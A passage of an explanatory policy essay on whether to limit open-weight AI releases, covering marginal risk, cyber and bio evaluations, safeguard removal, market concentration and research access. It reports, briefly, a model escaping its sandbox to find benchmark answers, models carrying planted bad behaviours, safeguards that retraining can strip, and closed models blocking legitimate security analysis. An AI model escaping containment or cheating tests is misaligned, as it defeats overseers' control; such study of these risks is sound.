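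These people disagree mainly about how much evidence of danger a government needs before it acts. Many could support a narrow limit on models that had failed a credible test while rejecting a cap like MIRI's, which applies even to models that no one has shown to be dangerous.

### What the objectors stand to gain

Forlini doubts the public-spirited language on all sides. Nvidia profits when many organisations run their own models, because they need chips, and it will need those customers more as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit sells a programming service built on other companies' models and wants cheaper ones. Its president, Michele Catasta, publicly welcomed the price pressure from China. Hugging Face, whose business is sharing models, has passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue, as its chief executive discussed in Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (2026), *Hugging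 Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing*.

OpenAI's motives are harder to judge, so its signature is weak evidence that open weights are safe. It mostly sells closed models, so signing appears to go against its own interests, which would normally give its support extra weight. But according to the reporting that The Decoder summarises, OpenAI had also lobbied for restrictions on its Chinese rivals. Forlini suggests that it may simply fear a government that decides which models companies can offer.

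Professors have less money at stake, but they still have an interest in the outcome. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own. He complains that self-interest on every side has kept the debate shallow. He also says the safety concerns are valid and that supporters of openness rarely explain who will keep paying to train the models.

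All this is a reason to discount claims that rest only on the speaker's word, such as Godfrey's prediction about start-ups, but it matters less where outsiders can check the facts. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. According to Uren, the company then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face benefits from telling this story, but other security teams can try the same analysis and see whether closed models' safeguards block them too.

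## Is open release dangerous enough to justify a ban?

Supporters of open models, who seldom claim that the models are harmless, argue that criminals already have search engines, textbooks, free hacking tools and closed AI services. They say a government that wants to ban a release should first show how much harm the release would add beyond what criminals can already do with these. Researchers call this added harm marginal risk. If it is small, a treaty would take useful models away from everyone and prevent very little harm.

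The demand is fair, and it rules out some weak arguments for a ban. Banning a model because it recites facts about a dangerous virus protects nobody if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

### A six-step test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the objection into a six-step test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapting the way computer security specialists analyse threats. One of their worked examples is using AI to search software for security flaws.

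| Step | Question | Their answer for flaw-finding in early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or state-backed attackers would search for flaws automatically |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Already serious: an attacker needs only one usable flaw, and automated tools have existed for years |
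| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layered security, defenders' own scanning, and rewards for reporting flaws |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Little: they knew of no attacker who had succeeded this way |
| 5. New defences | How easily can defenders respond? | Fairly easily, by using similar models to find and fix flaws |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models do not tip the balance towards attack |

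The fourth step can also involve comparing an open model with a closed one. Companies can monitor how people use a closed model, but Kapoor and colleagues doubted that companies could reliably tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.

Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that favour openness, including Hugging Face, Meta and EleutherAI. The test doesn't always favour open models, though. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk when they applied it to fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let people with no skill target a specific person, and there were already victims. They thought it infeasible to stop these models spreading, since many run on a phone or laptop. A treaty on frontier models would therefore do little about the best-documented harm from open models.

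They also checked seven published studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. They acknowledged that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show on its own that open release makes society less safe.

### What the US government concluded in 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, took a similar view in July 2024. It found too little evidence about marginal risk to conclude either that restrictions on weights were appropriate at the time or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and consider intervening if a risk crossed them.

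It recommended that the government track, among other things, the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model gaining it. Officials can use that time to study the closed model and decide what to do before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

NTIA was advising on American policy, but it noted that restrictions on weights would depend heavily on other countries agreeing to them. That favours a treaty over a national ban, if there is to be any limit. The finding is now dated, because it covers the evidence on models from the time of Llama 3, and NTIA expected the balance of risks and benefits to change.

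### Hacking ability since then

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave both kinds of model 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to those for someone with over ten years' experience. Among the open models, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

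The testers also ran the models against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Together these results gave the estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and none includes active defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than they appeared. Built-in safeguards barely interfered. A full run against the network cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, close to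 AISI's figure.

Evidence from the same month was more favorable to the objectors. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American exercise, included a test of whether models could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

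That reassurance lasted about three months. In October Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, after removing cyberattack material from its training because the weights would be public. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and K3 had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore removed about ten points of a 57-point gain over K3.

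AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, reports that the released model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, a leading closed model from June, on three new simulated networks that were better protected than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level. The gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, but both had become much more capable.

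Closed models have since improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help and by routes its designers had not planted. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model with this ability, and with safeguards that are easy to remove, in the first half of 2027.

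With these results, the 2024 answer at step four of the test no longer holds. Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably call the marginal risk low when no one was known to have used an open model successfully for this purpose, but an open model can now carry out long attacks on simulated networks for the price of a restaurant meal. There is still no evidence of actual victims. The tests measure ability under laboratory conditions, not how many real attacks succeeded because the attacker had an open model rather than a closed one.

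#### Marginal to what?

Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already open, scored 85.7% on the same test of exploiting flaws. K3.1 Pro scored 81%, so on that measure it added nothing to what an attacker could already download. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Any developer can meet that standard by staying slightly behind its strongest rival. Because the frontier keeps moving, each release in a long series can meet the standard while the total danger grows a great deal.

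A company deciding whether to release one model is right to compare it with existing models. A treaty would bind many developers at once, so its drafters should compare a world in which releases continue with one in which they stop. That difference is much larger than the difference any single release makes, and it is missing from most discussion of marginal risk.

### Biological weapons

The evidence on biology is thinner and harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for an attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

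In August 2025 OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become if someone altered it to do harm. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for high biological risk. This is the right kind of test for an open release, because it assumes that someone will alter the model. But Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that no outsider oversaw the decision to release gpt-oss, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

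Tests on people have been more comforting, though perhaps less than they first appeared. In a 2025 trial by the organisation Active Site, language models did not improve novices' performance in a biology laboratory. A common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that frequent wrong advice was another cause. Models from 2026 give correct advice more often, so the trial is weak evidence about the models people can download now.

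Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments put far too much weight on the need for tacit knowledge. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but explosives differ from viruses, so it doesn't show that the same person could have made a biological weapon. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, stresses that the standard tests are far from an estimate of real danger, which is a problem for anyone on either side who wants to cite them.

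Closed models have better safeguards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, of 52 models, the least cautious refused under 10% of dangerous requests and the most cautious refused nearly all. No open-weight model came close to the top. In 2025 major developers added safeguards because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific review. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that open models are generally four to eight months behind closed ones. If biology follows that pattern, open models have probably already reached the level where such help can't be ruled out, and users can remove their safeguards. This is inferred from general ability, not measured directly.

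A treaty might also cover the wrong models. Besides chatbots, biologists use specialised AI tools that work with DNA and proteins. BISI reports that 23% of the best of these tools have high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of that group are fully open-source. Only 3% of 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. NTIA noted that some such tools have only hundreds of millions of weights, so a treaty that covered only models trained with a large amount of computation would miss them.

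### Can developers leave out the dangerous parts?

If developers could publish models that lacked dangerous abilities, much of the case for a ban would disappear. Refusal training can't produce such models because it leaves the abilities in place. Two other approaches look more promising. Developers can filter the training data so that the model never learns the dangerous material, or alter the weights so that later retraining works badly.

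The best-known filtering experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They removed text relevant to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on up to 300 million word fragments of such text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and the team detected no loss of other abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and a model with a search tool can look up such information.

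Filtering seems to work less well for hacking. Moonshot kept general coding skills in K3.1 Pro, and a model that can read and repair complicated code has most of the skills needed to break it. That probably explains why Moonshot's cuts made such a small difference.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, built tests of whether attempts to reduce the dangerous abilities of specialised biology models hold up. The tests check the models' understanding of viruses in several ways, including whether they can predict the effects of mutations. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), concludes that filtering alone is insufficient because people can partly recover the missing abilities. It also describes a form of "weight locking" for open genetic models, which leaves their ordinary behaviour intact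 and makes common kinds of retraining less effective at restoring restricted abilities, but does not guarantee that retraining will fail. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can now help remove such protections, so a safeguard that relies on the attacker's lack of skill may not last.

Özcan and colleagues report the usual criticisms, that these techniques damage useful abilities or that people find ways around them, but think it is far too early to give up on them. Hedlin wants the United States to pay for better techniques by committing tens of billions of dollars in advance to laboratories that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. He also proposes sharing the methods with China, much as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. This is a serious alternative to a ban,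 but even good safeguards would need some rule requiring their use, because a laboratory that ignored them could still publish whatever it liked.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Moonshot says that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after its July break-in. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders can use a model's speed to greater effect because they have better access to their own systems. This may well be right for software in the long run, because attackers can't use a flaw against anyone who has installed the fix.

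An attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, but a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade every customer to install it. Plenty of small businesses and hospitals will be months late. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders, and a release limit would lengthen it. *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that frontier AI has changed the calculation of risk for all organisations, many of which can't react quickly.

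Preparation time helps only defenders who can use the closed models, and Hugging Face found that those models' safeguards blocked its investigation. A treaty that kept open models from defenders while closed services still blocked legitimate security work would waste part of the time it gained. Its supporters should want it to include verified access for security teams.

The Chinese government seems unconvinced that wide access favours defence. In October it proposed rules that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

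The defenders' argument is much weaker in biology, because nobody can send out a vaccine in days the way a company can send out a software fix. Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder an attacker whether the instructions came from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. Governments should tighten screening with or without a treaty, but they haven't finished doing so, which is the argument for delaying some releases.

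### Loss of control

The dangers discussed so far involve a person misusing a model. Many treaty advocates worry more about an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes and that nobody can stop. Kapoor and colleagues left out such takeover scenarios and said their framework does not account for "unknown unknowns".

The gap is hard to fill. Marginal risk can be written as a simple product:

added expected harm = (chance of the harm with release − chance without it) × size of the harm

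For fraud or hacking, analysts can estimate the probability and size of the harm from past cases and correct the estimates as new cases appear. If a release raises the chance of a billion-dollar attack by one in a hundred, the added expected harm is $10 million, which a government can compare with the benefits. Loss of control has no past cases at the scale people fear, and if one occurred, there might be no one left to correct the estimates. If the harm were the death of all eight billion people, raising its chance by one in a million would mean 8,000 expected deaths. But nobody can measure a difference that small, so the result depends entirely on the probability the analyst assumes.

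Treaty advocates conclude that waiting for evidence is the wrong approach to this risk. Objectors can reply that multiplying probability by harm would justify banning almost anything, since even a small probability gives an alarming number if the disaster is large enough. Both points are sound, so more test results alone are unlikely to end the disagreement.

The danger of open release depends partly on what it adds to the risk from closed laboratories. If a closed laboratory is going to lose control of a stronger system first, an open copy six months later changes little. Release matters more if laboratories keep their own systems under control, because it would then give the same ability to thousands of people who take no precautions. There is limited evidence for this concern. Constantin notes that in August Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and went online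 to find the answers to a benchmark. Cheating on a test is far less serious than taking over the world, but K3's weights were already public, so Moonshot could not correct every copy.

### Who has to prove what

The signatories of the July 2026 letter want rules tied to demonstrated harms. NTIA likewise thought that restricting access to weights "should require significant evidence of risk", because restrictions would burden everyone who uses open models. Özcan and colleagues reverse the burden of proof in *Beyond the Binary*, arguing that developers should open a model only when credible evidence shows that the risks can be effectively mitigated.

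These positions differ more in their starting points than in how they read the evidence. People who see releasing a model as like publishing software expect whoever wants to forbid it to give reasons, while people who see it as like selling a new drug expect the developer to justify the release. People who work on weapons control tend towards the second view, and some of them now study open models. UNIDIR's *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced a project by the UN's disarmament research institute on how malicious groups could get hold of AI and whether existing arms control agreements offer a response. In November 2026 the institute published *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which covers the growing risk that open-source AI spreads to malicious non-state groups and why policy has not kept pace. The institute's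 interest is not in itself evidence of marginal risk.

Each rule also makes it hard for the side with the burden of proof to meet it. NTIA warned that prohibiting releases would cut off the evidence needed to judge them. If a rule requires demonstrated harm from open models, the evidence comes too late. Tests on closed models could give an earlier warning, but only if governments had already agreed which results would trigger a limit.

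## Would limits entrench the leading companies?

A limit on release could prevent real harm and still do damage by protecting the companies that already lead. Objectors argue that such rules burden small developers and remove the free models that hold prices down. They also argue that confining powerful AI to a few firms and governments gives those few too much power over everyone else. People often call both claims "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, but the first is economic and the second is political, and either could be true without the other. Higher prices are a nuisance if AI is an ordinary product, but sole control of a technology that outperformed every human expert would be alarming even if the owner charged nothing.

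### A hypothetical licence

Testing a model, securing its weights and paying lawyers cost roughly the same whether a developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Suppose a treaty required a licence, costing $30 million a year to obtain and keep, to publish or sell any model above a threshold. Suppose also that two developers each charge $3 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. These figures are invented.

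| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $60 million | $30 billion |
| Tokens sold per year | 20 trillion | 10,000 trillion |
| Licence cost per year | $30 million | $30 million |
| Licence cost as a share of revenue | 50% | 0.1% |
| Licence cost per million tokens | $1.50 | $0.003 |

The large developer can ignore the cost, but the small one has to raise its price by half or find the money elsewhere. A small developer that publishes its weights is even worse off, because other companies can host the model and sell access to it without paying anything towards the licence.

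This matters less at the frontier, because an organisation that can pay for a frontier training run can usually find another $30 million. The cost is the greatest burden for developers just above the threshold, and more small developers will be in that position as computation gets cheaper.

### What open models do to prices

Losing free rivals would probably do more to entrench the leading companies than the paperwork would. A customer who can download a good model has a reason to refuse a high price for a closed one. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a credible open release therefore restrains closed companies' prices even if nobody switches to it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed broadly like OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price.

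*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that each major open release led to measurable price cuts by closed competitors. It also reports that a standard index of concentration in the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086. The index adds up the squares of companies' percentage shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. Open models can't account for the whole drop, since closed companies also compete with one another.

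Estimates of open models' share of AI usage vary widely, even among those based on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, put the share at about a third by late 2025. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue put it at 20%, according to MIT Sloan. The investor Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports 69.1% in a later snapshot. OpenRouter's customers can switch models with very little effort, so all three figures probably overstate how much the wider economy relies on open models.

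Nagle and Yue also found that most customers stayed with closed models, even though open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance on release and cost 87% less to run. They estimate that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. Brand loyalty, switching costs or ignorance must already protect the leading companies with no treaty in force, which complicates the objection that limits would entrench them.

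#### How close the competition is

Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December 2026 and compared it with other open and closed models (Amazon, 2026). The results depend heavily on the kind of work. The scores below are out of 100.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks from Amazon's own businesses | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
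| Very long tasks from the same private set | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science, a public science test | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

The best open model beat both closed models on the public coding test, but the closed models were about three times as good on very long tasks.

Ergo averaged $1.41 per task on the first test, which Amazon's cloud division says is a tenth of what Opus 5.5 cost. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) cautions that retries and human review could reduce the saving. A rough calculation suggests that a success would cost about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with Opus if failed tasks could simply be run again. But someone has to check each attempt, and Opus becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $40 in an engineer's time.

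A small independent trial had a similar result. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Bien describes having Ergo and Opus each prepare a web page for a podcast episode. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, but Opus supplied 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, and Bien thought its extra care was worth the higher price.

The biggest open models are not always cheap either. According to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, Moonshot launched K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, only modestly less than its closed rivals. Someone still has to pay for the chips that run an open model. A treaty that ended new open releases would therefore raise costs most for routine work that a program can check automatically. For the hardest tasks, customers already have little choice but to use a closed model.

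### Howard's argument about power

The best-known version of the political claim is in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

Howard points out that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. He argues that a regulator who insists on that guarantee has to limit the public to a narrow, filtered service. The few people inside the company keep full access, so they can retrain the model, study its workings and use it to build better models, which increases their advantage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, everyone who wants to compete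 will try to steal the full model, bribe someone for it or train their own. Society then divides into "haves" and "have-nots", and some of the haves may become more powerful than any state.

Howard also considers what happens if AI does not become overwhelmingly powerful. In that case, he says, the rules would be unnecessary and might bring some regulatory capture, but "we can live with it". His argument therefore depends on the premise that AI may become overwhelmingly powerful, which anyone who supports a treaty for fear of superintelligence already accepts.

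He was attacking national and European rules, and a licensing treaty would be worse by his reasoning, since a developer who was refused a licence at home would have nowhere else to go. (A treaty could also divide countries into haves and have-nots.)

Howard says that restricting weights is futile because they are so easy to copy, but he also says that the restriction will give a few organisations a dangerous monopoly. If copies leak everywhere, those organisations won't have much of a monopoly. He could answer that leaks would mostly reach criminals and governments while honest people went without. That is plausible, but the danger would then come from who holds the weights rather than from how few hold them.

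Howard would prefer to regulate how people use AI, with strict rules for high-risk applications and mandatory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Such rules would work on a hospital or a power company, but they would do little about an anonymous attacker with a downloaded model.

Others have since taken up the political claim. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a handful of closed providers dominate American AI, because those providers could then obtain policies that keep newcomers out. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's systems to the mainframe computers of the 1960s. Personal computers eventually replaced many mainframes, but AI models are growing and moving into ever larger data centres. This growth would push the industry towards concentration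 even if governments did nothing.

### The accusation against Anthropic

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (22 July 2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed laboratories stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said the scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. When Anthropic then declined to sign the industry letter defending open weights, some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

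Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading closed laboratory, answered on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the objectors that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal".

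Amodei supports three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He speaks well of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. If failing the tests blocked publication, the requirement would be an international release limit of the kind objectors oppose, though much narrower than a ban.

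His statement answers the literal charge but doesn't remove the suspicion behind it. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI also depend on closed models, yet both signed the letter. Chip controls would hold back the Chinese laboratories that publish the strongest open models. A test that applied equally to everyone could still favour closed models, because their users can't remove the safeguards. This is a real safety advantage as well as a commercial one, so Anthropic's motives can't settle whether the test is a good idea.

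Anthropic has also backed rules that would cost it money. According to Axios, it endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general seek penalties, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A cynic would say Anthropic can afford tests that its smaller rivals can't. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's worries about cyberattacks credible but thinks restricted access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

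### Do open weights discourage investment?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, made the opposite economic argument after Kimi K3's launch in July. He called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", because companies that compete with free models have less reason to spend on chips, data centres and the next frontier model. If open weights dominated, he argued, private investment might disappear and the state would have to provide AI as public infrastructure, which he called "full AI communism". He said that while he was in government, supporters of open models had lobbied him for a federally funded data centre, costing at least $10 billion, where start-ups could train models and give them away.

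In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, Stout (2026) replied that private companies and volunteers supply open-source software without any need for the state to take over. Linux copies much of what Windows and macOS do, and it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry, where companies earn money from the products built on top. Stout also argued that free models are little threat to frontier models if customers keep paying for them, and that if customers leave, the frontier models were not worth their price. He concluded that a ban would mainly give a few American companies a "legally protected moat".

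The dilemma ignores how long a company needs to recover its costs. Suppose a company spends $3 billion developing a model that earns $500 million a month above its running costs, so it would break even after six months. If a free model of nearly the same quality appears after four months and most customers leave, the company loses about $1 billion, even though customers thought its model was well worth the price. It may then spend less on its next model. Linux is also an imperfect comparison, because new versions of it didn't each require a multibillion-dollar training run.

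In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert accepts Ball's economic argument that strong open models reduce closed laboratories' profits and valuations, which slows frontier development. Lambert considers this a net good because it spreads power and gives society more time to deal with new capabilities. thezvi adds that open models can also speed up frontier development, since everyone can build on them.

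If Ball and Lambert are right, a treaty that stopped open releases but did not limit training might speed up the race, because closed companies would earn more from each model and have more to spend on the next one. That would work against people who want a treaty because they fear superintelligence, and it is an argument that any treaty should limit training.

### Open models need rich companies too

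Supporters of limits reply that open weights have not given power to ordinary people. Training a strong open model is expensive, and several of the developers are very large companies. Gillin (2026), in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*, notes that Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and that Amazon runs it on chips it designed. Amazon's licence lets anyone run and change the model for free, but a company that offers it as a service needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in annual revenue. For Amazon, an open model is partly a way to attract customers to its data centres.

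Running such a model privately is also expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Stored at one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 35 H100 chips, which cost roughly $1.1 million at 2025 prices. Even Moonshot, the model's developer, stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Most people who use large open models will rent access from a company, much as they would with closed models.

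This reply is correct about who holds the chips but understates the effect of publishing weights. When dozens of companies can host the same model, none of them can charge much more than the others or cut a customer off from it. Publication also helps challengers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that a developer short of chips can use its rivals' data centres to spread its model, and Lambert notes that Chinese laboratories have raised far less capital than American ones.

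Limits on open release would probably help OpenAI and Anthropic more than Amazon. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) concludes that open models compete mainly with the model itself, which is one part of a bundle that also includes distribution, data and customer relationships. A company that earns most of its money from models is more exposed to this competition than Amazon, which can charge for hosting open or closed models.

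### Would a race concentrate power more?

A company that wanted to entrench itself would be unlikely to ask for a training cap like MIRI's, which would cancel its next product.

Scher and colleagues also answer the political claim. They admit that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, such as putting AI chips in central facilities, monitoring training and tracking researchers. But they think the present course is far more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight and few ways to remove them. They say a halt would prevent anyone from gaining that position and give governments time to create better institutions. To guard against abuse of the new powers the agreement would create, they suggest shared control among countries,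 narrow legal authority and transparency.

An objector could say that open release offers a third option, in which no company stays far enough ahead to dominate. That may work while progress is steady. But Howard himself expects people with full access to a leading model to use it to build better ones faster than everyone else. If AI does most of the research, a lead of a few months could grow very large before the next open release. MIRI's reply is persuasive to anyone who expects this soon. For someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary, if very useful, technology, there is no race to absolute power, and the powers the treaty gives governments are the bigger worry.

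### Which limits protect incumbents?

A licence that only large companies can obtain would entrench them, because they could easily afford it and keep improving their models while smaller rivals waited for permission. Banning the publication of weights without restricting closed training would also entrench them, even if there were no fees. It would remove the free alternative, raise closed companies' profits and leave a few firms with increasingly powerful systems, which is almost exactly the future Howard describes.

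Mandatory tests fall in between. They would add little to a small developer's costs if a public body paid for them and exempted weaker models. But they would still tend to keep the most capable open models off the market if those models failed because users could remove their safeguards.

A cap on everyone's training might preserve the leading companies' advantage, but it would not let them pull further ahead, so the usual charge of regulatory capture doesn't fit. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep selling their existing closed models, while no newcomer could legally train one as large. Better training methods would normally erode that advantage, but the draft restricts research into them. The main check on the incumbents' prices would then be the open-weight models that other developers had published before the treaty, such as Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

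## Would limits damage safety research and open science?

Many AI safety researchers work on open-weight models, so a limit meant to reduce danger could also slow their work. The signatories of the July 2026 letter on Microsoft's website argue that open weights let a broad community find a model's weaknesses and build safeguards. People with less to gain commercially agree with much of this. Stephen Casper, who researches how to make open models harder to misuse, says in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that these models "enable a lot of safety research". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes them as easier to study, but warns that their spread can't be reversed.

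How much a limit would damage this research depends mostly on its threshold, because nearly all of the research uses models far smaller than frontier models.

### What researchers do with the weights

Researchers use the word "activations" for the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it works through a text.

| Task | Through a typical commercial service | With the weights |
|---|---|---|
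| Test how the model answers | Yes, though hidden instructions and filters may affect the result | Yes |
| Read its activations | No | Yes |
| Alter its activations as it runs | No | Yes |
| Retrain it on chosen data | Sometimes, by the company's method | Yes, by any method |
| Repeat the test years later | Only while the company runs that version | Yes, if someone kept a copy |

Reading a model's activations can reveal things that its answers do not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this field, describes models with a deliberately planted bad behaviour that standard tests missed but researchers could detect from the activations. Altering the activations shows whether a pattern in them causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. Retraining a model shows which data give it a bad trait and how easily its safeguards can be removed.

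Companies that sell retraining of their models place narrow limits on it. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) found that OpenAI's service accepted a file of at most 512 megabytes and reported only a few measures of error and accuracy. A researcher could not see what had changed inside the model.

Closed models are still good enough for some safety work. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept using them to prove that a behaviour is possible, since one case of a commercial chatbot deceiving a user shows that the behaviour exists. They consider closed models unsuitable for research into internal mechanisms. Even open weights aren't always enough for that research, since some questions also require the training data.

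### Studies that used open models

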